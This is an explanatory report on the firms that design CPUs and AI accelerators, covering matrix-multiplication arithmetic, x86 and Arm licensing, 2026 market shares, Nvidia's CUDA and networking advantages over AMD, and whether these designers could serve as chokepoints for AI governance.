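# Who designs general-purpose processors and AI chips, and which designers are chokepoints for AI governance

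## CPUs, AI accelerators and the firms that design them

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip at the centre of a PC or server, built to run any program. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the parallel arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers, much faster than a CPU can. Data centres that train and run AI models contain both, but the accelerators do nearly all of the models' arithmetic and are the most expensive equipment there. The American firms Intel and AMD design nearly all the CPUs that use x86, the instruction set (the set of commands a processor can execute) of most PCs and servers. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators sold on the open market, with AMD a distant second.

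AI chips are the most important physical input to building and running AI systems, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A handful of firms design these chips, so a government with power over those firms might have power over AI. A firm is a chokepoint if AI developers could not get around it soon enough to matter. Whether these firms are chokepoints depends first on whether one kind of chip can replace another and which firm does what in producing them.

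### Why AI arithmetic suits a different chip

A CPU fetches and carries out a program's instructions in sequence, and each step may depend on the last. For example, a payroll program needs the salary before it can calculate the tax. Designers therefore devote much of a CPU's area to executing a short queue of varied instructions quickly. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the result as a small number of powerful cores (complete processing units) that handle a few tasks at a time.

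An AI model stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, in grids called matrices, and it processes text or images by multiplying matrices over and over. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online AI hardware textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) reports that layers built on matrix multiplication took 99% of the running time of a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

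Suppose a model represents each of two words by two numbers, and one layer of the model has two artificial neurons with two weights each. The words form the rows of the left-hand matrix and the neurons form the columns of the right-hand one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot5+2\cdot7 & 1\cdot6+2\cdot8\\ 3\cdot5+4\cdot7 & 3\cdot6+4\cdot8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

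Each entry of the result pairs one word with one neuron and does not depend on the other entries, so the 22 can be computed without the 19. A single arithmetic unit that performs one multiply-and-add per tick of the chip's clock needs eight ticks for the whole product. Four units, one per entry, need two ticks. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) treats the entries as parallel work but the running total inside each entry as serial, and on that account any extra units would sit idle.

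*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the general rule that multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes 2*mkn* operations. For the example, that gives 16, made up of eight multiplications and eight additions (counting the addition of each first product to zero). Real matrices are far larger. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, spread over nearly 17 million entries that can be computed independently. One unit would need 69 billion ticks, while ten thousand units would need under 7 million if memory could supply the numbers fast enough.

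Memory can usually supply data fast enough for matrix multiplication, because the chip reuses each number many times. Two *N* × *N* matrices hold 2*N*² numbers and their product takes 2*N*³ operations, so the chip performs *N* operations on average for each number it fetches. Adding the same two matrices would take only half an operation per number fetched. *How to Scale Your Model* singles out matrix multiplication because it involves far more arithmetic per byte of memory than almost any other algorithm. The advantage shrinks when a chatbot writes one word at a time for one user, since the left-hand matrix is then a single row and each weight is used for just one multiplication and one addition. Memory speed then limits how fast the chip can work, which is one reason why accelerators carry expensive, very fast memory.

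The Megatron-LM paper puts a single pass through one transformer layer at 24*Bsh*² + 4*Bs*²*h* arithmetic operations, where *B* is the number of passages, *s* is the length of each in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *h* is how many numbers represent each token. One passage of 2,000 tokens with *h* at 10,000 takes about 5 trillion operations, and large models have dozens of such layers. Training takes four times as many operations per passage by the same count.

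Accelerators gain further speed by using less precise numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding, and a circuit that multiplies numbers with fewer bits needs fewer transistors, so more circuits fit on the chip. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Together, these features make AI-specialised chips much more cost-effective than CPUs for training. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, estimated the advantage at 10 to 1,000 times. A companion study, Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, equated a thousandfold gain with 26 years of CPU progress at the historic pace of Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Both studies came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Such a wide range is a rough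 guide at best, but training a leading model could already cost $100 million at the time, so even the low end implies a cost of $1 billion on CPUs. CPUs can run simpler AI tasks, but a frontier developer who lost access to accelerators could not use CPUs instead.

### GPUs, custom accelerators and programmable chips

The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, where finding the colour of each pixel also takes many small, independent calculations. Researchers later found that the same parallel cores suited neural networks, and designers have since adapted GPUs for that use. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a modern Nvidia GPU contains general parallel cores and separate Tensor Cores that only multiply matrices, and that Intel's and AMD's GPUs have similar parts.

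A custom accelerator is a chip that a firm designs, or has a partner design, for a single large user. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known example, and Amazon's Trainium is another. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU at its simplest as a core specialised in matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. Engineers call such chips application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) because their circuitry suits one kind of work. According to Hwang, specialised circuits are faster than general ones, but they have fewer uses, are hard to change after manufacture, and cost so much to design that they pay off only in large quantities.

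A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of standard logic blocks whose connections the buyer configures after manufacture. The buyer can therefore load a new circuit design without replacing the chip, but a purpose-built chip is usually cheaper to run for a fixed task at large scale.

These categories overlap. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* points out that the GPU was an ASIC for graphics before people found other uses for it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs still have features that TPUs lack, for work such as genomics, but both now have special circuits for the same matrix arithmetic. CPUs overlap with AI chips too. Outlook Business' *XPU, GPU, TPU* notes that Nvidia's Grace Hopper combines a CPU and a GPU in one product, and CSET's *A Growing Yard* identified 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs that appeared powerful enough to reach thresholds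 in US export rules for AI chips. The term "custom" refers to whom a chip is made for, not to its circuit design, so a TPU-like chip would be a merchant chip if a company sold it to any buyer.

### From a specification to a working chip

Designers start by specifying what the chip must do. They turn the specification into a logic design, which models the circuit as connected components, and then into a physical layout that places every transistor and wire. They simulate and check the design along the way. According to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), engineers drew these layouts by hand until the 1970s. Chips can now have billions of transistors, so designers depend on specialised software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms.

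Chip designers also design for one particular factory process. The factory supplies a kit with the information needed to lay out and test a chip for that process, so a designer cannot simply send the finished files to a rival plant. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google took 27 months to go from its first TPU to its second, and 15 months for each of the next two.

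Manufacture, or fabrication, begins when the layout becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils for light. The factory covers a disc of silicon with a thin film and a light-sensitive coating, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches the pattern into the film. It repeats this for dozens of layers, forming the transistors first and then the metal wires that connect them. Hundreds of steps have to go right, and a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

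The finished disc holds many chips in a grid. In the packaging stage, workers and machines cut them apart, test them and seal the good ones in a casing with connectors. This was long a cheap step for most chips. AI accelerators have made it harder, because packaging now also joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that come mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. For Nvidia's H100 accelerator, the foundry TSMC mounts the GPU alongside six of these stacks. Epoch AI thought this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip output in late 2025. Even a dominant designer may therefore be unable to ship more chips.

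### The kinds of firm

Intel is the main example of a designer with its own factories. It designs its CPUs, makes many of them and sells them under its own name. Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it designs and sells chips but pays other companies to make and package them. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries and is now fabless too. Fabless designers avoid the cost of building a factory, which for a single advanced plant could already reach $20 billion when Hwang wrote.

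Foundries manufacture chips for other firms, and Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. Its executives said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, a figure the OECD repeats. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips but all rely on TSMC to make them. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has had to build a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls cut back its access to TSMC.

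Cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing from their data centres, now also design chips. Like Nvidia, they outsource manufacturing, but they design mainly for their own services. Many use a design partner. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, name Broadcom, which designs proprietary chips jointly with large data-centre operators, including Google. Sharing the design work between two firms makes it harder to tell whom a government would have to deal with.

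Intel's and AMD's CPUs and Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are commodity chips in the sense that they are standard parts sold to any buyer. Economists use "commodity" more strictly, for products that are interchangeable across suppliers and compete on price. Memory chips come close to meeting this definition, but accelerators do not. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and buyers cannot easily switch to a rival's chip because much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system.

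### How the field looked from 2017 to 2020

Hwang's account describes a period when GPUs were the leading AI chips, but it was unclear how long that would last. In the third quarter of 2017, Nvidia held 72.8% of the GPU market and AMD held the rest. These shares cover GPUs for all uses, so they are only a rough guide to the AI market. In FPGAs, Xilinx led with 53% in 2016, followed by Altera with 36%. Intel had bought Altera in 2015. No major company was mass-producing custom chips (ASICs) for machine learning and selling them to the public. Google offered its TPUs only to some researchers and, in limited amounts, through its cloud service.

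Google claimed that the TPU ran trained models 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs and CPUs. Nvidia objected that the comparison left out its newest chips, and the industry had no common test to settle the dispute. Hwang left open whether specialised hardware would displace the GPU.

Two years later Khan and Mann wrote that GPUs were mostly used for training models, FPGAs mostly for running them, and ASICs for either. They found that American firms dominated the design of all AI chips, while Chinese designers were far behind and depended on American design software. Khan and colleagues, using data from 2019, described Intel and AMD as a long-standing duopoly in CPUs for laptops, desktops and servers, and Nvidia and AMD as dominant in stand-alone GPUs. Microprocessor sales were then $56.2 billion, compared with $11.9 billion for stand-alone GPUs. They added that few highly specialised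 ASICs were widely sold, because most of the markets were too small to recover the cost of design. Custom accelerators have since changed this. By the end of 2025 Google had shipped more AI chips than any designer except Nvidia, most of them to its own data centres.

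## General-purpose processors: Intel, AMD and the Arm designers

Khan and colleagues called Intel and AMD a "duopoly", which is still accurate for x86 chips. *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel shipped 65.9% of x86 processors in the second quarter of 2026 and AMD 34.1%, based on estimates by Mercury Research, an American firm that tracks processor sales. Other firms sell too few x86 chips to register in these estimates. The term is less accurate for CPUs as a whole, since Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia now design processors that use Arm, a rival instruction set.

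### Why x86 has only two large designers

A finished program is a list of numbered commands, and it cannot run on a chip where those numbers mean something else. Software for the x86 instruction set has been accumulating since 1978, when Intel introduced the 8086 processor. IBM chose a close relative of that processor for the first IBM PC in 1981. A firm that has a program's source code (the text its programmers wrote) can translate it for another instruction set and retest it. But many businesses depend on old programs whose source code they do not have, so they keep buying x86 machines.

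Patents keep most firms from designing x86 chips. Intel and AMD hold patents on x86 instructions and on the circuits that execute them. Patents last about 20 years, so those on the earliest x86 chips have expired, but both firms keep adding instructions that new software uses.

AMD entered the business because IBM wanted a second supplier. Under a 1982 agreement, Intel shared its processor designs with AMD, but it stopped with the next major generation, the 386. The two firms fought over the agreement until they settled in 1995. AMD kept the right to sell x86 chips and began to design its own. In 2003 it released a 64-bit version of x86, which lets a program use far more memory. Intel adopted it a year later, and from then on each firm needed the other's patents.

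The present licence dates from November 2009. Earlier that year, Intel had accused AMD of breaching the previous one, from 2001, by spinning off its factories. The two firms settled that dispute together with AMD's antitrust claims. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion, and each firm licensed the other's patents, including any filed over the next five years. AMD also gained more freedom to use outside factories, which later helped it move x86 production to TSMC.

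The 2009 agreement between Intel and AMD ends automatically if either firm comes under new control, and each firm then loses its licence to the other's patents. Both sides would have strong reasons to sign a new licence quickly, but each could hold out for better terms, so a third firm cannot count on entering the x86 business by buying one of the two. A minority stake, such as the one Nvidia took in Intel, does not end the agreement.

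### How Intel and AMD divide the x86 market

Mercury publishes one total for PC and server processors and a broader one that also includes game console chips and processors embedded in other equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's share was 30.7% on the narrower count and 34.1% on the broader one. Its share is higher on the broader count because it designs console chips, while Intel has no large console business. Even on the narrower count, Intel's share was below 70% for the first time since 1995.

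Intel's share of all x86 units recovered slightly in the third quarter to 66.1%, still below the 69.1% it held a year earlier (Lilly 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). The table gives AMD's share in each part of the market, and Intel has the rest. The revenue figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*.

| AMD's share of x86 processors, 2026 (%) | Units, Q1 | Revenue, Q1 | Units, Q2 | Units, Q3 |
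|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 33.2 | 46.2 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Desktops | 33.2 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| Notebooks | 28.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 | above 28.9 |
| All x86, including consoles and embedded | 32.6 | – | 34.1 | 33.9 |

Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* noted that AMD's third-quarter notebook share was a record. On desktops, AMD lost five percentage points in three months. HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026) reports that Mercury found the cause hard to identify, but thought Intel had probably moved chips to desktops as laptop demand weakened. AMD was short of supply and depends more than Intel does on gamers, who could not get enough graphics cards. Quarterly shares can therefore reflect supply as much as buyers' preferences.

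In servers AMD's revenue share is much higher than its unit share. AMD's average price relative to Intel's is its revenue share divided by its unit share, over the same ratio for Intel:

$$\frac{46.2/33.2}{53.8/66.8}\approx 1.7$$

Tom's Hardware attributed this gap to the popularity of AMD's expensive processors with many cores. Some of the gap may also come from how the two firms classify their products. Intel counts processors for networking and storage equipment as server chips, but AMD does not. Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, also compared only the firms' main server lines, Intel's Xeon SP and AMD's EPYC. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD had 46.4% of units on this basis in the second quarter. Martin's figures imply 43.5% for the first quarter on the same basis, which is close to AMD's revenue share. AMD is therefore closer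 to Intel in mainstream server processors than the usual figure of one third suggests.

AMD held about a quarter of the server market in 2006, lost nearly all of it, and started again with the first EPYC processor in June 2017. By Mercury's count, AMD's share of x86 server units rose from under 1% at the end of 2017 to about 7% at the end of 2020 and about 23% at the end of 2023. AMD moved EPYC to a new TSMC manufacturing process in 2019, while problems with Intel's equivalent process delayed Intel's competing server chips until 2021.

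HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share* reports that AMD's share of server revenue rose from 36.4% at the end of 2024 to 41.3% a year later, and then by five more points in a single quarter. In that quarter, AMD's server shipments grew strongly while Intel's were roughly flat, according to HotHardware.

### Arm processors in PCs and servers

Arm is a British company that licenses its instruction set and ready-made processor designs to other firms. Its most important user in PCs is Apple, which began replacing Intel's processors in its Macs in 2020 and supplied software that translates old x86 programs. Qualcomm and MediaTek sell Arm chips to other PC makers, and Nvidia is entering the market with RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs. Mercury put Arm's share of PCs at 14.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*. heise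 online's *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel* reported a share of 13.6% two quarters earlier, most of it Apple's.

Arm has grown faster in servers. Amazon designs an Arm processor called Graviton for its own data centres, Google has Axion and Microsoft has Cobalt. Nvidia's Grace works alongside its GPUs in large AI systems. Mercury estimated that Arm had 13.2% of server units in the first quarter of 2026, after shipments nearly doubled in a year. TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* notes that these estimates are somewhat uncertain. When Amazon installs its own Graviton chips, there is no processor sale for outsiders to count.

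TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, estimates a higher share for Arm: just above 10% of server processors in 2025 and above 20% in 2026, with a forecast of 30% for 2027 (reported in 蘇, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*). TrendForce expected AMD to have about 27% in 2026, which would leave Intel with roughly half. On these numbers, Intel is the largest supplier, and the Arm designers together nearly match AMD.

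Some published shares for Arm are far higher because they measure revenue from whole servers. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) put servers without x86 processors at 44.8% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The research firm IDC, which published the figures, counts the price of the complete machine, so when Nvidia sells a rack of GPUs with Grace processors, the GPUs' value counts towards the non-x86 share. A server with GPUs cost nearly $170,200 on average, against nearly $13,000 for one without accelerators.

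Arm's large share of server revenue is mostly a result of Nvidia's success in accelerators. *Arm架構伺服器超越x86，成為AI領域最大平台* (蕃新聞, 2026) cites IDC first-quarter data showing that servers without x86 processors brought in $58.7 billion, of which $53.0 billion came from machines with accelerators. That leaves $5.7 billion for ordinary servers, which have no accelerators. The same subtraction for x86 leaves about $29.3 billion, or around 84% of the revenue from ordinary servers.

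Arm prefers to measure its share among the largest cloud companies, and by June 2026 it put that share above 50%, according to *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud* (Wang, 2026). The figure is Arm's own and covers only a few buyers, but they run much of the world's AI computing. Old software protects Intel and AMD less here than in offices, because these buyers own the source code of their main services and so can leave x86 more easily than most firms. Arm reported that Google had moved more than 30,000 applications to Arm processors, including Gmail and YouTube, and intended to move most of its more than 100,000.

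Nvidia first sold CPUs mainly for use with its GPUs, but it has also shipped hundreds of thousands of servers that contain only Grace processors, according to Roach (2026) in *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*. Its next CPU, Vera, is for AI agents. A customer who buys a complete Nvidia system no longer needs a processor from Intel or AMD.

### Arm as licensor and competitor

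Arm charges firms a fee for a licence and royalties on the chips they ship. Some licensees, such as Apple, license only the instruction set and design their own processor cores. Others start from Arm's finished core designs, as Amazon did with Graviton. 蕃新聞 reported that Arm had revenue of $4.92 billion in the year to March 2026 and that its data-centre royalties more than doubled. Arm's revenue is small next to the sales of the chips that depend on its licences. By comparison, AMD's data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

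Arm's legal position is stronger than its revenue suggests, because every designer of Arm processors needs its permission. Arm can refuse a newcomer, but it cannot easily withdraw rights it has already sold to a large customer. After Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up with an Arm licence, in 2021, Arm argued that Qualcomm needed new consent to use Nuvia's designs. In December 2024 an American jury found that Qualcomm's existing licence covered the resulting chips. A designer who wants to avoid Arm can use RISC-V, an instruction set that is free for anyone to use, though much less server software exists for it.

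Arm has begun to compete with its licensees. Its first data-centre processor of its own, the AGI CPU, has 136 cores and is made by TSMC, according to Hardware Compass' *Az Arm uralja az AI-szerverek processzorpiacát* (2026). Arm expects its own data-centre chips to bring in $15 billion a year by 2031, about three times its present total revenue. Its customers therefore have to license technology from a rival, much as Intel and AMD do from each other, but they have no patents that Arm needs in return.

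### Chinese CPU designers

Chinese firms have entered the market in several ways. Zhaoxin, a joint venture between the Taiwanese firm VIA and the Shanghai city government, sells x86 processors under VIA's rights. Hygon built its x86 chips on a design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. After the US government restricted exports to Hygon in 2019, AMD did not license its newer designs to the venture. Huawei and Phytium design Arm processors. Loongson created its own instruction set, so it does not need a foreign licence, but its customers need software rebuilt for its chips.

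These firms sell mainly in China, which accounted for $26.4 billion of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about 16% of the world total, according to Stolarski and colleagues. It is hard to tell from Mercury's market-share figures for Intel and AMD how much of that market Chinese CPUs have won.

### AI agents and the demand for CPUs

Accelerators need a host CPU to start the program, fetch data from storage, prepare it and pass it to them. Because the accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic, one CPU could serve many of them. TrendForce gives a past ratio of one CPU to eight accelerators.

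AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software, need more CPU capacity. When an agent fixes a bug, for example, an accelerator does the matrix arithmetic that lets the model read the code and write a correction. The agent then builds the program and runs its tests on a CPU, and the model reads the results and tries again. A data centre that runs thousands of agents at once needs enough CPU capacity to run this kind of software for all of them. TrendForce expects the ratio of CPUs to accelerators to move towards one to two, or even one to one.

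Server CPU shipments have risen, which is consistent with this account. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) counted 8.13 million server CPUs from Intel and AMD in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier, while PC shipments fell. It cited AI agents as one reason for the server growth. TrendForce, which also counts Arm processors, estimated growth of 31% for all of 2026. If Arm's share rose from about 10% to 20% as the market grew by that much, Arm processors made up about half of the increase.

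Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said agents were becoming the "next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". Su has an interest in promoting that view, but AMD's sales support at least part of it. Its server revenue from both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter. Mercury's figures imply that AMD's server units grew by only about half over the same period, since total x86 server shipments rose 20% and AMD's share went from 27.8% to 35.5%. AMD must therefore have earned at least roughly 30% more per processor, through higher prices, a shift to more expensive models or both.

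The average price of a server without accelerators also rose by about a third in a year, from roughly $9,800 to nearly $13,000, according to Stolarski and colleagues. Vendors mainly blamed memory prices and component rationing, so the increase is weak evidence of higher CPU prices. Buyers responded by ordering parts and finished systems further ahead. Intel reportedly signed ten long-term CPU supply agreements, including one with Google.

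Neither Intel nor AMD could meet demand in 2026. TrendForce reported that Intel lacked the factory capacity to fill its orders and had delayed new products because of manufacturing and packaging problems. AMD also had extra orders, but tight capacity at TSMC limited what it could ship. The Arm designers Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft depend on TSMC as well, so switching to their processors would not avoid that limit.

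The share of demand that comes from agents is still uncertain. Jon Peddie Research noted that the ratio of GPUs to CPUs had risen in cloud inference (running trained models for users), whereas TrendForce expects it to fall. TrendForce's projection draws on the server racks that companies plan to install, so a fall may not yet show in shipments. Either way, a shortage of CPUs can now delay an AI data centre that already has its accelerators.

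## AI accelerators on the open market: Nvidia and AMD

AMD earns nearly half of all x86 server processor revenue, but it is a small competitor to Nvidia in AI accelerators. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter was $8.5 billion, less than half of it from accelerators.

### Revenue and margins

AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-centre business, which combines EPYC server CPUs with Instinct AI accelerators. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an account of AMD's call with analysts, reports that AMD expected its AI revenue to overtake its server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. AI revenue was therefore still the smaller part in the third quarter, at less than $4.3 billion.

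Nvidia's figure includes the networking equipment that connects its chips. Computing products made up 80 to 85% of its data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI. If that share still holds, computing products brought in $86 billion to $91 billion, at least 20 times as much as AMD's accelerators. AMD's figures in the table come from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026).

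| Latest quarter, 2026 | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Data-centre growth over a year | 110% | 97% |
| Accelerators (estimate) | $86–91 billion, including some CPUs | under $4.3 billion |
| Gross margin, whole company | 74.8% | 54% |

AMD was not catching up with Nvidia in that quarter. Its data-centre revenue grew by 97% over the year, but its server CPU revenue more than doubled, so its accelerator revenue must have grown by less than 97%. However, AMD had only just started to ship its newest accelerator in volume.

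Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. A product that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $39,700 at Nvidia's margin and about $21,700 at AMD's. The comparison is imperfect because AMD also sells PC processors and game console chips, and does not publish a margin for accelerators alone. Still, a margin as high as Nvidia's would be hard to sustain if buyers could easily buy an equivalent chip elsewhere. Nvidia forecast a lower margin of 71 to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

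### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips (GPUs) for other calculations. A programmer writes a kernel, which is a small program that thousands of the GPU's arithmetic units run at once on different data. CUDA's compiler translates the kernel into the GPU's instructions. Nvidia then wrote libraries of fast, ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for the layers of neural networks. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers build models, calls these libraries automatically, so researchers who write only Python still benefit from Nvidia's years of engineering.

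The OECD describes CUDA as essentially the industry standard, and says AMD has struggled to catch up partly because it started later. CUDA also runs on almost any Nvidia card, including the gaming cards that students buy, so many programmers learnt it before they had access to a data centre.

Code written purely in PyTorch is fairly easy to move to AMD's chips, because PyTorch also runs on them. Kernels that leading developers write themselves and tune to one chip are harder to move. For example, Nvidia's GPUs execute instructions for groups of 32 parallel threads, while AMD's Instinct chips use groups of 64. A kernel that assigns work in groups of 32 can leave half the units idle on an AMD chip. Engineers have to find such problems, rewrite the code, check that the model still gives the same results, and make sure that thousands of chips can run it for weeks without failing.

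Much of the cost of moving from Nvidia to AMD is the same whether the customer buys a thousand chips or a million. Suppose the move takes 100 engineers one year and costs $50 million. That is 0.5% of a $10 billion order, which a modest discount would cover, but 50% of a $100 million order. CUDA therefore ties small customers to Nvidia much more tightly than the largest ones.

Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. Secwatch.observer reports revenue of $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from other data-centre customers. Revenue from the other customers rose 195% in a year, and the figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by only about 71%. Software is only one possible reason for the difference, because large cloud companies also have their own chips, and the smaller clouds that buy from Nvidia may serve the same AI developers.

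AMD's alternative to CUDA is ROCm, a mostly open-source set of tools and libraries first released in 2016. It includes a programming language that closely follows CUDA and a tool that translates much CUDA code automatically. According to 东方财富网, the latest version, ROCm 10, starts large clusters faster and handles failures during long jobs better. These improvements matter most to customers that run large clusters, which AMD is now trying to win.

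Compilers that target several kinds of chip reduce the work further. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer write a kernel in a form of Python and works out many of the details for an Nvidia or AMD chip. PyTorch has used Triton to generate kernels automatically since 2023. Expert programmers can often still write faster versions of the few kernels that take up most of a model's running time, especially on new chips. For a large AI company, even a 10% loss of speed can cost more than the engineers needed to avoid it.

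AI systems can now do part of that expert work. AMD told analysts that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, the company's AI model, got Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of AMD's MI355X accelerators in a weekend, with strong performance. ROCm also has an agent that measures where a program is slow, tries changes and checks the results, which AMD said cuts weeks of work to hours. AMD has a commercial interest in promoting this example, and Anthropic already used its chips, so the engineer had earlier work to build on. But if the example is typical, a 100-engineer port is becoming a much smaller job, and CUDA's advantage for Nvidia will shrink most among customers who could never afford such a team. The same tools speed up work on Nvidia's chips and make it easier to move to chips from Google or Amazon.

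Secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open AI models and maintains popular libraries for using them. Those libraries run on top of CUDA but also support AMD's chips, so AMD would then depend on its main competitor to keep that support working well.

### Networks that make many chips work as one

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers divide them among many. In the matrix example at the start, one entry was 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. If one chip holds the weight 5 and another holds the weight 7, the first computes 5 and the second computes 14, and they have to exchange these results to get 19. A model divided this way needs exchanges in every layer, and the chips may sit idle during each one, so a faster chip helps little if its connections are slow.

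Nvidia connects GPUs within a rack through its own technology, NVLink. In the Blackwell generation, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for each GPU, 18 times as much as a 400-gigabit network connection. Nvidia's most common Blackwell product, the NVL72, uses NVLink to join 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. Nvidia also sells equipment for linking racks, based partly on technology from Mellanox, a networking company it bought in 2020. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre networking revenue grew from $3.7 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, to $20.4 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

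Networking makes it harder to switch suppliers because the customer has to replace a whole system. An AMD GPU cannot replace one of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72. Epoch AI collected price estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for one such rack with the first Blackwell chips. Data-centre operators also plan power and cooling around the rack, and developers divide a model according to how many GPUs share the fast connections.

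AMD now sells a comparable rack of 72 accelerators, Helios. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others have backed UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators within a rack, so that customers can combine equipment from different suppliers. AMD told analysts that Helios has faster connections within the rack than its competitor. But customers only began using the first Helios racks in the third quarter of 2026, whereas Nvidia sold NVL72 racks in large numbers in 2025. It is too early to know how reliably Helios works at that scale.

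### Yearly generations and advance orders

Nvidia used to release a new design about every two years. It shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in late 2024. It now also releases upgrades between generations, such as the H200 in 2024 and the B300 in mid-2025, and it shipped the next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2026. Customers switch to new designs quickly. Epoch AI estimated that Blackwell made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025, and Nvidia said it was nearly 70% of computing revenue in the following quarter.

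Chip design takes so long that a competitor must aim to beat an Nvidia product that does not exist yet. A customer that moves its software to AMD also takes a risk, because it may have to pay to move back if AMD's next chip falls behind.

On the other hand, Nvidia's customers also have to rewrite code to get full performance from new generations. CUDA programs usually run on the next Nvidia chip without changes, but they may run far below its peak speed. The second version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for one of the most demanding steps in a transformer, reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. It reached 75% after its programmers redesigned it for that chip. For customers who have to retune their most important kernels anyway, switching to AMD adds less extra work. AMD has also moved to yearly releases.

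Nvidia also orders manufacturing, memory and packaging far in advance. According to secwatch.observer, its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The increase is about twice AMD's expected revenue for 2026. Because suppliers can expand only slowly, a competitor with a good chip may be unable to produce enough of it, and a customer who wants to switch has to wait. If demand for AI falls, however, the commitments could leave Nvidia with parts it cannot sell.

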